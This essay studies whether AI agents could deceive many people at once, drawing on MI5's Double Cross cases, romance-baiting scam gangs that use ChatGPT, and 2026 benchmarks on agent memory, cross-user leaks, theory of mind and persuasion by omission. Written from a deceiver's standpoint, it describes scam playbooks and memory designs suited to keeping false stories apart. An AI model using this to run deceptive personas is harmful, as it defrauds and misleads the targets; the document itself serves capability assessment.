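The most elaborate of the cases began without any organisation. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism, offered to spy for Britain in 1941 and was turned away three times. MI5's *Agent GARBO* recounts that he then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to London as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports from an imaginary Britain using a guidebook, reference books and a few magazines. In *Imaginary convoy*, a first-person account attributed to Pujol, he says he tried to introduce new information gradually, but his first message announced three sub-agents, in Glasgow, Liverpool and the west of England.

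Working alone, he made mistakes. He reported that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, which anyone who knew the city's drinking habits would have found odd. The Germans apparently knew no more about Glasgow than he did. The error went unnoticed only because nobody checked it against public information.

The British brought Pujol to London in April 1942 and gave him a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 the two had invented 27 sub-agents (28 by another MI5 count) with full life stories, including a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and the network exchanged more than 500 radio messages with Madrid in the months before the Normandy landings. This was too much invention to keep consistent from memory, and the records on Pujol's case filled more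 than fifty volumes.

Invented agents have advantages over real ones. The Germans couldn't arrest or interrogate them, and MI5 could change their lives to suit its needs. When the Germans wanted a report on the Isle of Wight, which a spy could hardly have entered, Harris and Pujol invented an adventurous secret journey there for one of their imaginary agents, a reckless young Venezuelan. The Germans believed it and thought more highly of him. Later, Harris and Pujol had him grow restless and move to Canada. They let another invented agent, a soldier whose division had no part in the final deception, fade from the reports. Masterman came to think that imaginary agents were on the whole better than real ones for deception, although the most truthful agents were usually better for other purposes.

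MI5 also learned to make an agent fail in ways that improved his reputation with the Germans. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of Pujol's agents sent a letter reporting a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter had an early postmark, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans said they were sorry about the delay and called his latest reports magnificent. On the night of the Normandy landings, Pujol tried to send a warning just before the troops arrived, but the German radio operator wasn't listening at the agreed time. Pujol complained bitterly, and the Germans trusted him more.

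Pujol told his most important lie three days after the landings, when he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England. A fictitious American army group of 150,000 men was supposedly waiting in south-east England to make it. The attack never came, but the Germans still kept 21 divisions near Calais through July and August, and at the end of July they told Pujol that he had won the Iron Cross.

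Predictions that failed as plainly as this one usually did an agent no harm. Masterman explains why, using earlier false reports of an invasion of Norway. The Germans had several explanations more believable than treachery. The agent might have exaggerated what he saw, the British might have changed their plans, or they might have fooled the agent along with everyone else. The German spy-masters also had a personal interest in these explanations, because their prestige, and presumably their income, depended on their agents' reputations. MI5 once deliberately ran an agent with crude blunders, hoping the Germans would see that he was under British control and trust its other agents more, but the Germans went on believing in him.

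In this case, the targets repaired much of the cover story themselves. People who have invested months in a source may explain away a contradiction that a stranger would notice at once. How far they do this will depend on the target. An Abwehr officer lost status if his agent turned out to be false, but an official who learns that there is no training centre may lose little by admitting it.

MI5 came to see a real person, Pujol's wife Araceli, as the greatest threat to the network. She knew about the deception because she had helped him set it up in Lisbon. According to The National Archives, she was lonely and homesick in London, where MI5 opposed her making friends among the Spanish community. In 1943 she threatened to tell the Spanish Embassy everything unless she could go home. Pujol proposed pretending that the authorities had imprisoned him because of her threat. She signed a statement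 accepting the blame and promising not to endanger his work. MI5 could not have predicted her actions from its fifty volumes of files, and it controlled her with a second deception. MI5 could not control others who knew about the network. A catalogue note in *British official records* mentions the contingency plans that Harris drew up after D-Day, when defectors from the Abwehr threatened the network.

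### Thousands of targets and a playbook

Modern fraud gangs have one worker deceive dozens of people at once, whereas MI5 used several people to maintain one persona for a single powerful enemy. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds affection or friendship by text over weeks before drawing the victim into a false investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of such operations in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of the 145, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were managers, money launderers, AI specialists and others higher up.

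The gangs divide the fraud into three stages. In the first, workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and find out who is worth pursuing. In the second, they build trust over weeks or months. In the third, senior staff persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform that shows invented profits. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division, and other gangs may divide the work differently.

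If each of the roughly 260 people in the lower stages kept up only 20 conversations, the division would have had over 5,000 targets at a time. The gang copes with this number largely by simplifying the task. Workers copy replies from scripted dialogues, follow playbooks for answering objections, and use fixed personas with a prepared past. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that trade because it made the woman seem too well off to want her targets' money, and because most men wouldn't ask detailed questions about it, so the worker would avoid many of the surprise questions that liars find hardest.

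The stories also don't have to fit together the way the manager's did. One victim's supposed girlfriend can work in beauty and another's in finance, since the two victims will probably never meet. The gang also moves promising targets from social media or dating sites to encrypted apps, away from the platforms' safeguards. The victims have only the pattern of the fraud in common, so a complaint about one persona can't alert many of them together, but a public warning that describes the pattern can.

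Workers ask early on for a target's age, job, family, hobbies, daily routine and investment experience, and the team uses the answers to decide whether to continue. It drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. This saves labour and spares workers much of the trouble of understanding difficult people, such as sceptics, well enough to win them over. A deceiver who needs one particular official's signature can't switch to an easier target.

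The arrangement also allows one person to take over from another. When a target trusts the persona enough, the worker must pass him to a senior operator, who continues the relationship under the same name and can read the earlier messages to see what the persona has said. By late 2024, workers were also using language models. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT daily, and workers routinely pasted in a victim's messages to get a suitable reply. None reported a language model running the whole trust-building stage by itself, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper. In a separate trial, the researchers had a language model run that stage by itself for seven days.

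The interviews are good evidence of how the work is organised, and participants gave consistent accounts of the handover to senior staff. The researchers found participants through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, and for safety they took notes without recording anyone. The interviews don't show how often the method fails, including what share of targets saw through the fraud in the first week. A gang that can replace lost targets by sending more messages has little reason to care about its failure rate.

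### Keeping the workers themselves in the dark

Scam workers know that they are deceiving people, but an organisation can also deceive its own staff. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation founded in the early 1970s, developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, so the programme had to stay secret from other governments and from most of its own workers. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people, most of whom believed that their work was meant to defend the country against a biological attack.

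This cover story worked because it fitted so much of what the staff did each day. Growing a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine involves many of the same steps as growing one to make a weapon. The organisation divided up the work and told each person only what their job required, so few people saw the pieces that didn't fit. Colleagues could talk at lunch without finding a contradiction because they had all heard the same story. Secrecy rules, backed by the threat of state punishment, discouraged them from comparing the details of their work, whereas the manager with the warehouse could only hope that the official and the colleague wouldn't meet.

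Compartments can't keep everyone ignorant, because somebody has to join the pieces together. The people who did this knew what the programme was for. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek had known for years that the weapons were real, but he had believed the Americans were secretly building them too. A visit to American sites in December 1991 convinced him they were not. So the programme had also depended on a false belief among people who knew its purpose.

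### What records and rules leave to judgement

Of the four abilities, memory is the easiest for an organisation to supply. A file or a chat log holds more than any liar could remember, and it outlasts the person who wrote it. The hard part is finding the right fact. Masterman thought MI5 had kept far too much, so that irrelevant detail often buried the important features of a case. In his example, a good case officer would say that an agent ought to be demanding money this week, because three weeks earlier he had claimed to have only £20 left. The figure was in the file, but somebody had to realise that a real spy would be desperate by now.

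Rules can also supply much of the consistency. A committee that approves every message can catch a contradiction before it goes out, and a playbook prevents many from arising. Keeping people in separate compartments stops them from seeing the contradictions that remain. But approval takes time, and a target may want an answer at once. A committee also can't check a claim against facts that none of its members know. The Germans once asked one of MI5's agents how to divide his dead grandmother's estate. Only the agent knew which relatives and lawyers were reliable, and the case would have collapsed if he hadn't been helping willingly by then.

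A model of each person is harder to write down. The gangs reduce it to a list of questions and a rule for dropping people, which is enough for the early stages but not for the last. Insiders said the last stage required improvisation and close attention to the victim's emotions, so the gangs gave it to their most skilled operators. MI5's officers likewise studied the temperament of every agent, since one who had changed sides to save his life might later feel ashamed and betray them. Masterman thought the best cases were those in which the officer had come to see and feel as the agent did.

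Planning over weeks needed the most judgement. MI5 could easily have an agent's invented job move him from Southampton to Aberdeen in April so that he could report from there in August, but in April it couldn't know where the armies would want him in August. Officers had to guess. They also had to keep the Germans from deciding what agents reported on. An agent facing awkward questions about troops in East Anglia might mention rumours of large movements in Scotland and offer to go and look, which the Germans could seldom resist.

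The hardest decisions came when a case seemed to be failing and an officer wanted to end it or risk it on one large lie. Masterman advised doing nothing that could not be undone. The German officer who ought to have become suspicious might have been posted to Russia, lost his records in an air raid, or never read them properly. Cases that MI5 left alone at such moments almost always revived, often in ways nobody there had expected.

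## Can AI agents remember what each person was told?

A computer can store as much text as MI5's fifty volumes on Pujol at almost no cost. Suppose an agent exchanges 100 messages with each of 1,000 targets, at 25 tokens a message. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and 25 is a realistic average. Messages average 23.5 tokens in *GateMem* (2026), a test of assistants that serve several people, and 29.8 in LoCoMo, an older set of conversations that *MemMark* (2026) describes. The agent's messages would total 2.5 million tokens. A database can store that in about ten megabytes, but a context window of one million tokens holds less than half of it.

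But the agent rarely needs all of it at once. Its history with any one target is only 2,500 tokens. Even 100 messages a day for two months would come to about 150,000 tokens, which still fits in the context window. So when the official asks how many places the training centre will have, software can often give the model everything the two of them have said. The task gets harder when a history is too long for the model to read reliably, or when the right reply depends on what somebody else has heard. The agent then has to find the relevant lines in the record at the right moment.

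### How agents bring back the past

Suppose the agent told the official in January that the centre would have fifteen places, and in February corrected this to twenty. The simplest way for the agent to remember is to copy the full history into the context window before each reply. This keeps every word, date and speaker, but the model has to find the right line among thousands and may pick the old figure of fifteen. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tested models on BEAM, a set of 100 generated conversations ranging from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Even models with long context windows did substantially worse as the conversations grew.

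Many agents use running summaries instead. After each session, a model writes a short account, which the agent uses in later replies. The summaries supplied with LoCoMo average 132 tokens for sessions of about 640, so they are roughly four-fifths shorter than the original text. Besides omitting details, a summary may keep "next Thursday" without the date of the message, which makes the phrase useless a month later. If the model summarises its own summaries, an early mistake can also remain in every later version.

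Another design stores every message and searches the store before each reply, for matching words or similar meaning. This keeps the original wording, but the model receives only what the search returns. A search for "places" may return both figures, fifteen and twenty, or only the older one. Search also fails when the message that matters doesn't resemble the new one. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026) found that similarity search missed information whose relevance was only implied. Such a search would probably also miss the connection Masterman's case officer made between an agent's last £20 and his need for money.

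Structured records go further than summaries. A model extracts separate facts, such as "training centre: twenty places", with a person and a date attached, and decides whether each one is new or replaces an older entry. This should handle the correction well, but the model can get any of these decisions wrong. If it misses the January figure, it has no entry to update in February, and if it attaches the figure to the wrong person, the official's answer ends up in the investor's record. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft and tested it on 672 messages from 93 simulated users. With the best of five models, it chose exactly the right operations for 58.8% of messages. On a measure that allowed for the effects of earlier mistakes, it scored 70.5%.

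The best design depends on the length of the history. *GateMem*'s medical conversations run to only about 3,400 tokens, and there GPT-5.4 answered 91.4% of legitimate questions correctly from the full history and 64.8% from search results. Search did better on longer histories in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), which used LongMemEval-S, a test with histories of about 115,000 tokens. Accuracy was 63.2% with a simple search over the stored messages and 22.2% with the full history in context. These histories nearly filled the answering model's window, which held at most 138,000 tokens, so a model with a larger window might do better.

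### From conversations with one person to conversations with many

Later tests of long-term memory follow the pattern of LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024. LoCoMo has ten conversations averaging about 17,000 tokens over 27 sessions, short enough for any current model to read at once. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each about a separate conversation history. Some concern a fact from one session, and others require combining several sessions, working out dates or noticing that a fact has changed. Some have no answer in the history, and the system should decline to answer them. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), questions about changed facts and dates are the most revealing, because the system has to know when each statement was true.

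In 2024, commercial assistants got only 30% to 70% right on an easier version of LongMemEval. CortexDB, which sells a memory system, now reports 93.8% on the version with 115,000-token histories, using Claude Opus 4.6 to write the answers. Its reported scores were 97.4% on changed facts, 91.7% on dates and 90.2% on questions that combine several sessions. Supermemory (2026) reports 97% overall, but labels this as recall within 20 search results, which normally measures whether a system finds the evidence, not whether it answers correctly. Another vendor, Mem0, lists a top score of 96.1% on LoCoMo and warns that vendors dispute several of the numbers in its table.

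A deceiver most needs to remember what it has said. LongMemEval includes 56 questions about what the assistant itself said earlier, and CortexDB's system answered all of them correctly. But each test question specifies what to look for. The official is more likely to mention that he has invited twenty-five trainees to the opening, and the agent must then notice that this conflicts with the number it gave him.

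Newer tests are harder. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks whether answers avoid facts that later sessions have invalidated. Wu, Ji and colleagues' *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) covers office work instead of chat, with 451 questions about what an agent should have learned from using particular websites. The most relevant tests for a deceiver of many people involve many speakers. In Yang, Lai and colleagues' *GroupMemBench* (2026), generated workplace chats average 2.7 million tokens, slightly more than the record of the 1,000 targets. Each question comes from a particular person, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two kinds of search and two memory systems. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Hindsight also rewrites its notes as new information comes in.

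| Type of question | Search by keyword | Search by meaning | Mem0 | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking distant messages | 40 | 36 | 22 | 42 |
| Changed facts | 25 | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Words that mean different things to different speakers | 14 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| The asker's own history | 41 | 47 | 20 | 41 |
| Dates | 55 | 33 | 17 | 55 |
| Facts nobody mentioned | 78 | 75 | 83 | 77 |
| Average | 43 | 38 | 26 | 46 |

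Plain keyword search beat four of the five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested. The four include HippoRAG, which had the best score on changed facts (27%), and two systems that the table leaves out for space. They lost mainly because most of the systems dropped information while storing it. The systems were designed to condense one person's history into short facts, which left out who had said something and whom they were replying to. Mem0 scored 5% on changed facts because it stored new statements beside old ones without working out which had replaced which. Hindsight's rewritten notes helped it connect different speakers' wording but also preserved decisions that the group had since reversed.

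These scores understate what agents can do in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that a search-based system had already failed to answer, and a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the memories. They also didn't test people, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person with the same chat logs would do. Still, the gap between about 94% with one user and 46% with a group is large. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) attributes such failures to losing track of who said what and how a group's situation changed. Its method keeps the original messages, labelled by speaker, alongside separate records for each person and group.

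A deceiver who talks to each target privately avoids part of this problem, since every message in a private conversation has a known author. The problem returns when one target mentions another. If the official says that the colleague has doubts about the lease, the agent has to record this as the official's claim about the colleague, and later remember which of them said it.

### When one person's facts reach another

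Carrying details from one target's conversation into another's can be as dangerous to a deceiver as forgetting them. If the agent mentions furniture storage to the official, it passes information between targets whom the manager tried to keep apart.

Current models have had little training in telling users apart. Their training data mostly consists of conversations with a single user, and the usual chat format has one label for "the user", whoever is speaking. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants shared by several people. In one task, the model guarded confidential information, such as salary data, while simulated users questioned it, some of whom falsely claimed to have permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a model that passes a short test may still leak information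 in a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9.

Too much caution would also hurt a deceiver. An agent that refused to discuss the training centre with the official, who has every reason to ask about it, would look suspicious.

The number of listeners also matters. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models notes about one employee that mixed private facts, such as a health problem, with useful ones, such as a preference for lighter shifts. The models then answered a colleague's question on the employee's behalf. Even when told who should not receive the private information, GPT-5.5 revealed it in 14.2% of cases if only one colleague would see the reply, and in 26.7% if the whole group would. Without such instructions, the group rate was 49.0% on the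 full set of 562 conversations. The strictest privacy instructions cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful replies fell from 82.0% to 65.8%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then asked the models simpler questions about the same conversations, such as who was present and who already knew the secret. Smaller Llama models often lost track of the participants. The strongest models made few such mistakes, but in many cases they leaked a fact after correctly answering that the group should not hear it. A better understanding of who knows what may therefore not be enough to stop leaks.

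*GateMem* tests the situation closest to that of a deceiver with one pooled memory. In each of its 91 simulated settings, about 13 people, such as the patients, relatives and staff of a clinic, tell one assistant things over time and later question it. The assistant knows who is asking and what the access rules are. With the full history in context, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 10.4% of the medical tests and 33.9% of the office ones. A search that took account of the rules lowered the office rate to 19.9%. In the medical tests, the rate barely changed, at 10.9%, but correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 91.4% to 37.1%.

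Many of the leaks were indirect. In one medical case, a relative asked which of two charts was the patient's, and some systems revealed the answer while appearing to withhold the details. Targets could learn something from a deceiver in the same way, by asking whether the building is for trainees or for storage.

The tests were designed to provoke leaks, so their leak rates don't apply to ordinary messages. But even rare leaks add up over 1,000 conversations of 100 messages each. If the agent writes half the messages, it sends 50,000 replies, and one leak per 10,000 replies would mean five leaks. Most targets might not notice a stray remark about furniture, though one who knew the colleague probably would.

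### Do separate stores prevent it?

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an investigation that traced leaks between users to searches of a shared memory that returned other users' entries. Johnson and colleagues prevent this in the database. Their system labels each memory public or private, and a search can return private memories only to their owner. With GPT-5.4, the labels were right 96.0% of the time. That is good for an office assistant, but a private fact mislabeled as public becomes available to everyone. A deceiver could avoid most of this risk by treating everything as private and storing it under the target who said or heard it.

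The software must then identify the target correctly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test in which two shop customers matched the same search, but the lookup tool showed only one. Agents changed the wrong customer's account and revealed that customer's data. Having the server also check the user's street prevented both errors, provided the user told the truth. A messaging account usually identifies a target more reliably than a name does, but not if the official writes from his wife's phone.

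More elaborate systems keep some memories private and share others. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Who Remembers What?*, with five simulated users and seven agents. Their software splits the record of each task into reusable lessons and protected material. The component that reads the protected material can write only to its owner's memory, so keeping a secret doesn't depend on a model's judgement when it saves a memory. Three of four versions never stored a planted private fact where another user could read it, in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth did so four times. Less sensitive information leaked more often, with one user's preferences about documents turning up in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. These figures cover only what was stored, not what the agents later said.

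Giving each person a separate memory does not guarantee that an agent will remember each of them well, although a target with a short history poses little difficulty. When each user-agent pair had only a private store, the share of the user's early preferences that the agent still followed fell from 87% to 44% over eight rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the preferences had to share limited room in the context window with some 1,700 notes about tasks. Their mixed system still followed 76%.

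Running separate copies of the model doesn't solve the problem if the copies share information. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs of multi-agent systems. Private information leaked through 27.2% of final outputs but 57.8% of internal channels (shared memory and messages between agents). A target never sees those channels, but anything that passes through them can enter the context window of the copy that writes to the target next.

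### The choice between shared and separate stores

Separate memory stores stop one target's story from reaching another, but they also hide contradictions. If the official hears that the lease begins in May and the investor hears June, each file is still consistent by itself. Johnson and colleagues' system could not detect the contradiction, because it compares a new private memory only with the same user's earlier ones. They designed it this way because comparing memories across users could itself reveal private information.

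A shared store would keep May and June together, but it would invite leaks and could also cause a subtler error. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang and colleagues point out that memory systems commonly resolve conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. This makes sense if there is a single truth to keep up to date, but a deceiver may need to keep both statements. If the system treats June as a correction, the agent will tell the official June next time, contradicting what it told him before, even though neither target had noticed a conflict.

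How much this matters depends on whether the targets know one another. A romance-baiting gang can keep a separate file for each victim and ignore contradictions between the files. If everyone hears the same story, the agent can keep one shared file of claims and a private file on each person. The manager had neither option, because her targets shared a building and had heard different stories. The choice is therefore hardest in a small deception among acquaintances, where storage is the smallest problem.

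MI5 avoided the choice because the Twenty Committee compared all the reports, while the agents mostly knew only their own. Software could divide the work similarly, with one process checking all the files while each copy that talks to a target sees only one. But the checker has to give those copies instructions, and an instruction never to mention June would reveal June to the copy talking to the official. The checker must also recognise conflicts between statements that share no words, such as a promise of trainees in every room and a promise of space for furniture. None of these tests measures whether a system can do this for a set of false stories.

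### How much is left to the model

Software provides most of the memory needed to deceive many people. It stores the record, keeps each person's file separate and finds most facts when someone asks about them directly. In *GroupMemBench*, systems failed to find the right message on 41% to 79% of the questions, depending on the system. On another 7% to 24%, the model had the message and still answered wrongly. Improving the search would therefore help more than improving how the model uses what it finds, at least in large group chats.

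The choice of model matters more when several people's information is in the context window together. In *GateMem*'s tests with the same office histories, DeepSeek-V4-Pro broke the access rules in 19.3% of tests, GPT-5.4 in 33.9% and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 69.0%. An operator who keeps each person's file separate doesn't need the model to keep their information apart, so the available software already comes close to what a deceiver needs to defraud strangers.

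When targets are linked, a person or a program has to decide when to look beyond the current target's file. For example, if an official writes that he will be at a dinner on Thursday, his file may contain everything he has said about the training centre but nothing about the colleague who will be sitting beside him.

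## Can AI agents track what each person believes?

An agent that read the official's file alongside the colleague's would learn what each of them had heard, but not what each thinks the other has heard. That belief often determines whether they compare accounts.

In a smaller deception, a deceiver tells Ana that Thursday's meeting is cancelled, to keep her away from it. Ben knows that it is not. What Ana thinks about the meeting is a *first-order belief*, and what she thinks Ben thinks about it is a *second-order belief*. What Ben thinks Ana thinks he believes would be a third-order belief, and so on. If Ana assumes that Ben has also heard about the cancellation, she has no reason to mention it. If she assumes that he hasn't, she will probably text him to save him the journey, and he will tell her that the meeting is going ahead. So the deceiver needs to know both whether Ana believes the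 story and what she thinks Ben knows.

Fifty targets can hold 2,450 second-order beliefs about a single fact. In general, n people can hold nf first-order beliefs about f facts, n(n−1)f second-order beliefs and n(n−1)²f third-order beliefs. For fifty people and twenty facts, that makes 1,000, 49,000 and about 2.4 million respectively. Most of these don't matter. Ana, for example, has no opinion on what most of the others think about the meeting. The deceiver can ignore such beliefs but has to notice when one starts to matter.

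A single conversation that the deceiver never sees can change several beliefs at once. Suppose Ben texts Ana that he will see her at the meeting on Thursday, and she replies that she thought it was cancelled. Ana now doubts that it was cancelled, and she knows that Ben expects it to happen. Ben has learned what Ana believed and that somebody misinformed her.

### Following who knows what in a story

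Psychologists usually test first-order beliefs with a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. Current models usually answer correctly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave first- and second-order versions to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake.

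In harder tests, people join and leave a conversation, and the model has to work out who missed what. On short conversations of this kind in *XToM* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered 44% of the belief questions correctly in one language, while GPT-4o answered 94% in that language and 83% in another. Having more characters doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), adding characters to stories of 100 events had almost no effect on how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 answered first-order questions.

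Higher-order questions are often easier than they look. If Ana and Ben were in the same room when the organiser cancelled a meeting, a reader can answer what Ana thinks Ben thinks by repeating what the organiser said. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked how many questions in older tests require the reader to use a different event for each level of belief. In Hi-ToM, a 2023 test with questions up to the fourth order, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions did, and 85% of the fourth-order questions had the same answer as a simpler question. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can follow nested beliefs.

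The researchers then wrote a test without this flaw, in which characters leave, arrive late, watch in secret and lie to each other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first four rows are for models that answered directly, and the fifth gives their average when they wrote out their reasoning first, on the half of the questions set in prose stories.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
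|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 35 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 14 |
| Average with written reasoning | 90 | 62 | 50 | 39 | 35 |
| Twenty people | 58 | 32 | 58 | 7 | 12 |

The comparison is rough because the people read only three of the stories and could not look back at them, whereas the models had the full text. The low scores at the fourth and fifth orders matter little for deception, since Ana's decision to text Ben depends on a second-order belief. But the best model still got more than a third of the second-order questions wrong when it answered directly.

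The format of the question can matter as much as its depth. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven possible answers, its score on the prose stories rose from 34% to 92%, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. A deceiver has to work out what someone thinks without such a list.

### Does more reasoning help?

You et al. found that the four models averaged about 60% on fourth-order questions with extended thinking, compared with 20% when they answered directly. In other studies, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on higher-order questions fell as its reasoning effort rose. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that errors were concentrated in the longest answers. Some of the extra reasoning must have done harm, because limiting its length improved accuracy, though hard questions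 may also have produced longer answers.

Splitting the work between a model and a program helped more than having the model reason for longer. You et al. had a model turn each story into a list of events, recording who saw each one and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then worked out the nested beliefs. This raised average accuracy on the prose stories from 55% with written reasoning to 77%, and with extended thinking the fourth-order score reached 83%. When the researchers corrected the lists by hand for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered every question correctly.

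So the models' main difficulty in these stories was noticing who had access to which fact. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *OmniToM*, where models had to list the beliefs of every character in a story. A deceiver could use software to track who had access to which fact, the part of the work that grows fastest with the number of people. But the software would need a record of the right events. A story includes everything that happened, whereas the deceiver's records would not include the texts between Ana and Ben.

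### Using a belief is a different task

A model can correctly answer that Ana thinks the meeting is cancelled but still predict that she will attend. *Position* (2024) distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others think or will do, from "functional" theory of mind, acting well in response to them. It gives evidence from simple games that a model can be good at either and poor at the other.

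*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B recognised what a character knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so much of the failure came from not using what it could already work out. Larger models sometimes fail in this way too. In *DialToM* (2026), models had to use a profile of a speaker's mental state to forecast how a conversation would continue, and GPT-5's reasoning did not use the profile in five of 50 sampled cases.

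In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create beliefs instead of describing them. The model had to move people and objects between rooms so that certain characters ended up believing certain things. For instance, to make Olivia think a laptop is in the break room when it is at reception, the model could show her the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about the same beliefs.

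Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly for 84% of the tasks that involved a false belief, but brought about the beliefs in only 34%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 81% and 48%. GPT-5 showed no such gap, answering correctly for 77% and bringing about the beliefs in 80%. The 40 human participants, who dragged figures around a screen, succeeded in 55%. GPT-5 also succeeded in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had got wrong. A model that fails a written test of theory of mind may therefore still be able to mislead people through its actions.

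The tasks got harder when more belief goals had to be met at once, and GPT-5's success rate fell to between 60% and 70% with three to five of them. The characters were also easy to deceive because they went wherever the model sent them, never talked to each other and never questioned why someone was moving the laptop. The result would apply to Ana only if she were equally passive.

Models do much worse when the other characters also act. In the hard tasks of *EnactToM* (2026), most of which involve two or three agents working in a simulated environment, seven leading models answered 45% of belief questions correctly on average. None completed any hard task consistently over three attempts. Gemini Pro, the best at answering, got 63% of the questions right but completed only 7% of the tasks in single runs. Models may have failed some tasks because of poor planning or coordination rather than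 a poor grasp of beliefs.

### Choosing what to reveal

The experiment closest to a deceiver's work, from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), tests whether a model can change someone's decision by choosing what to tell them. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The target initially prefers C and would choose B if it knew everything. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and not certain others. The persuader can't lie, so it has to mislead by omission.

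Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared o3 with human persuaders in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using three kinds of target. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, and had to find out by asking in the other. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | People, hidden | o3, target's mind revealed | People, revealed |
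|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| A person playing a role with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| A person with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the program when it had to find out what the target knew and valued. It asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. When it could see the target's knowledge and values, it did far better than people.

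The weakness mattered much less with human targets. In the hidden condition with role-players, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded about half of them, partly because people volunteered information the program had not revealed. But given what they had heard, the role-players almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, and some chose a proposal that suited both sides, so this success doesn't show that o3 fooled them. The results for people with their own opinions are less certain. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because the targets' first choices didn't match the values they had stated.

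Even so, a deceiver with a single cooperative target may not need a good model of that person. It can offer many arguments and rely on one of them working. This is riskier with several targets, because Ana might repeat any unnecessary detail it gives her to Ben.

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models in the 160 workplace scenarios of *SOTOPIA-TOM*, where three to five agents each hold some of the facts and can post to the whole group or message one another privately. Each agent has to give the right facts to the right colleague, keep others secret and find out what it needs. GPT-5 had the best combined score, 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were worst at asking questions. In about 80% of the cases where an agent failed to request a fact it needed, it never asked anyone for it. Conversations ran for about 18 rounds but produced almost nothing new after the fourth.

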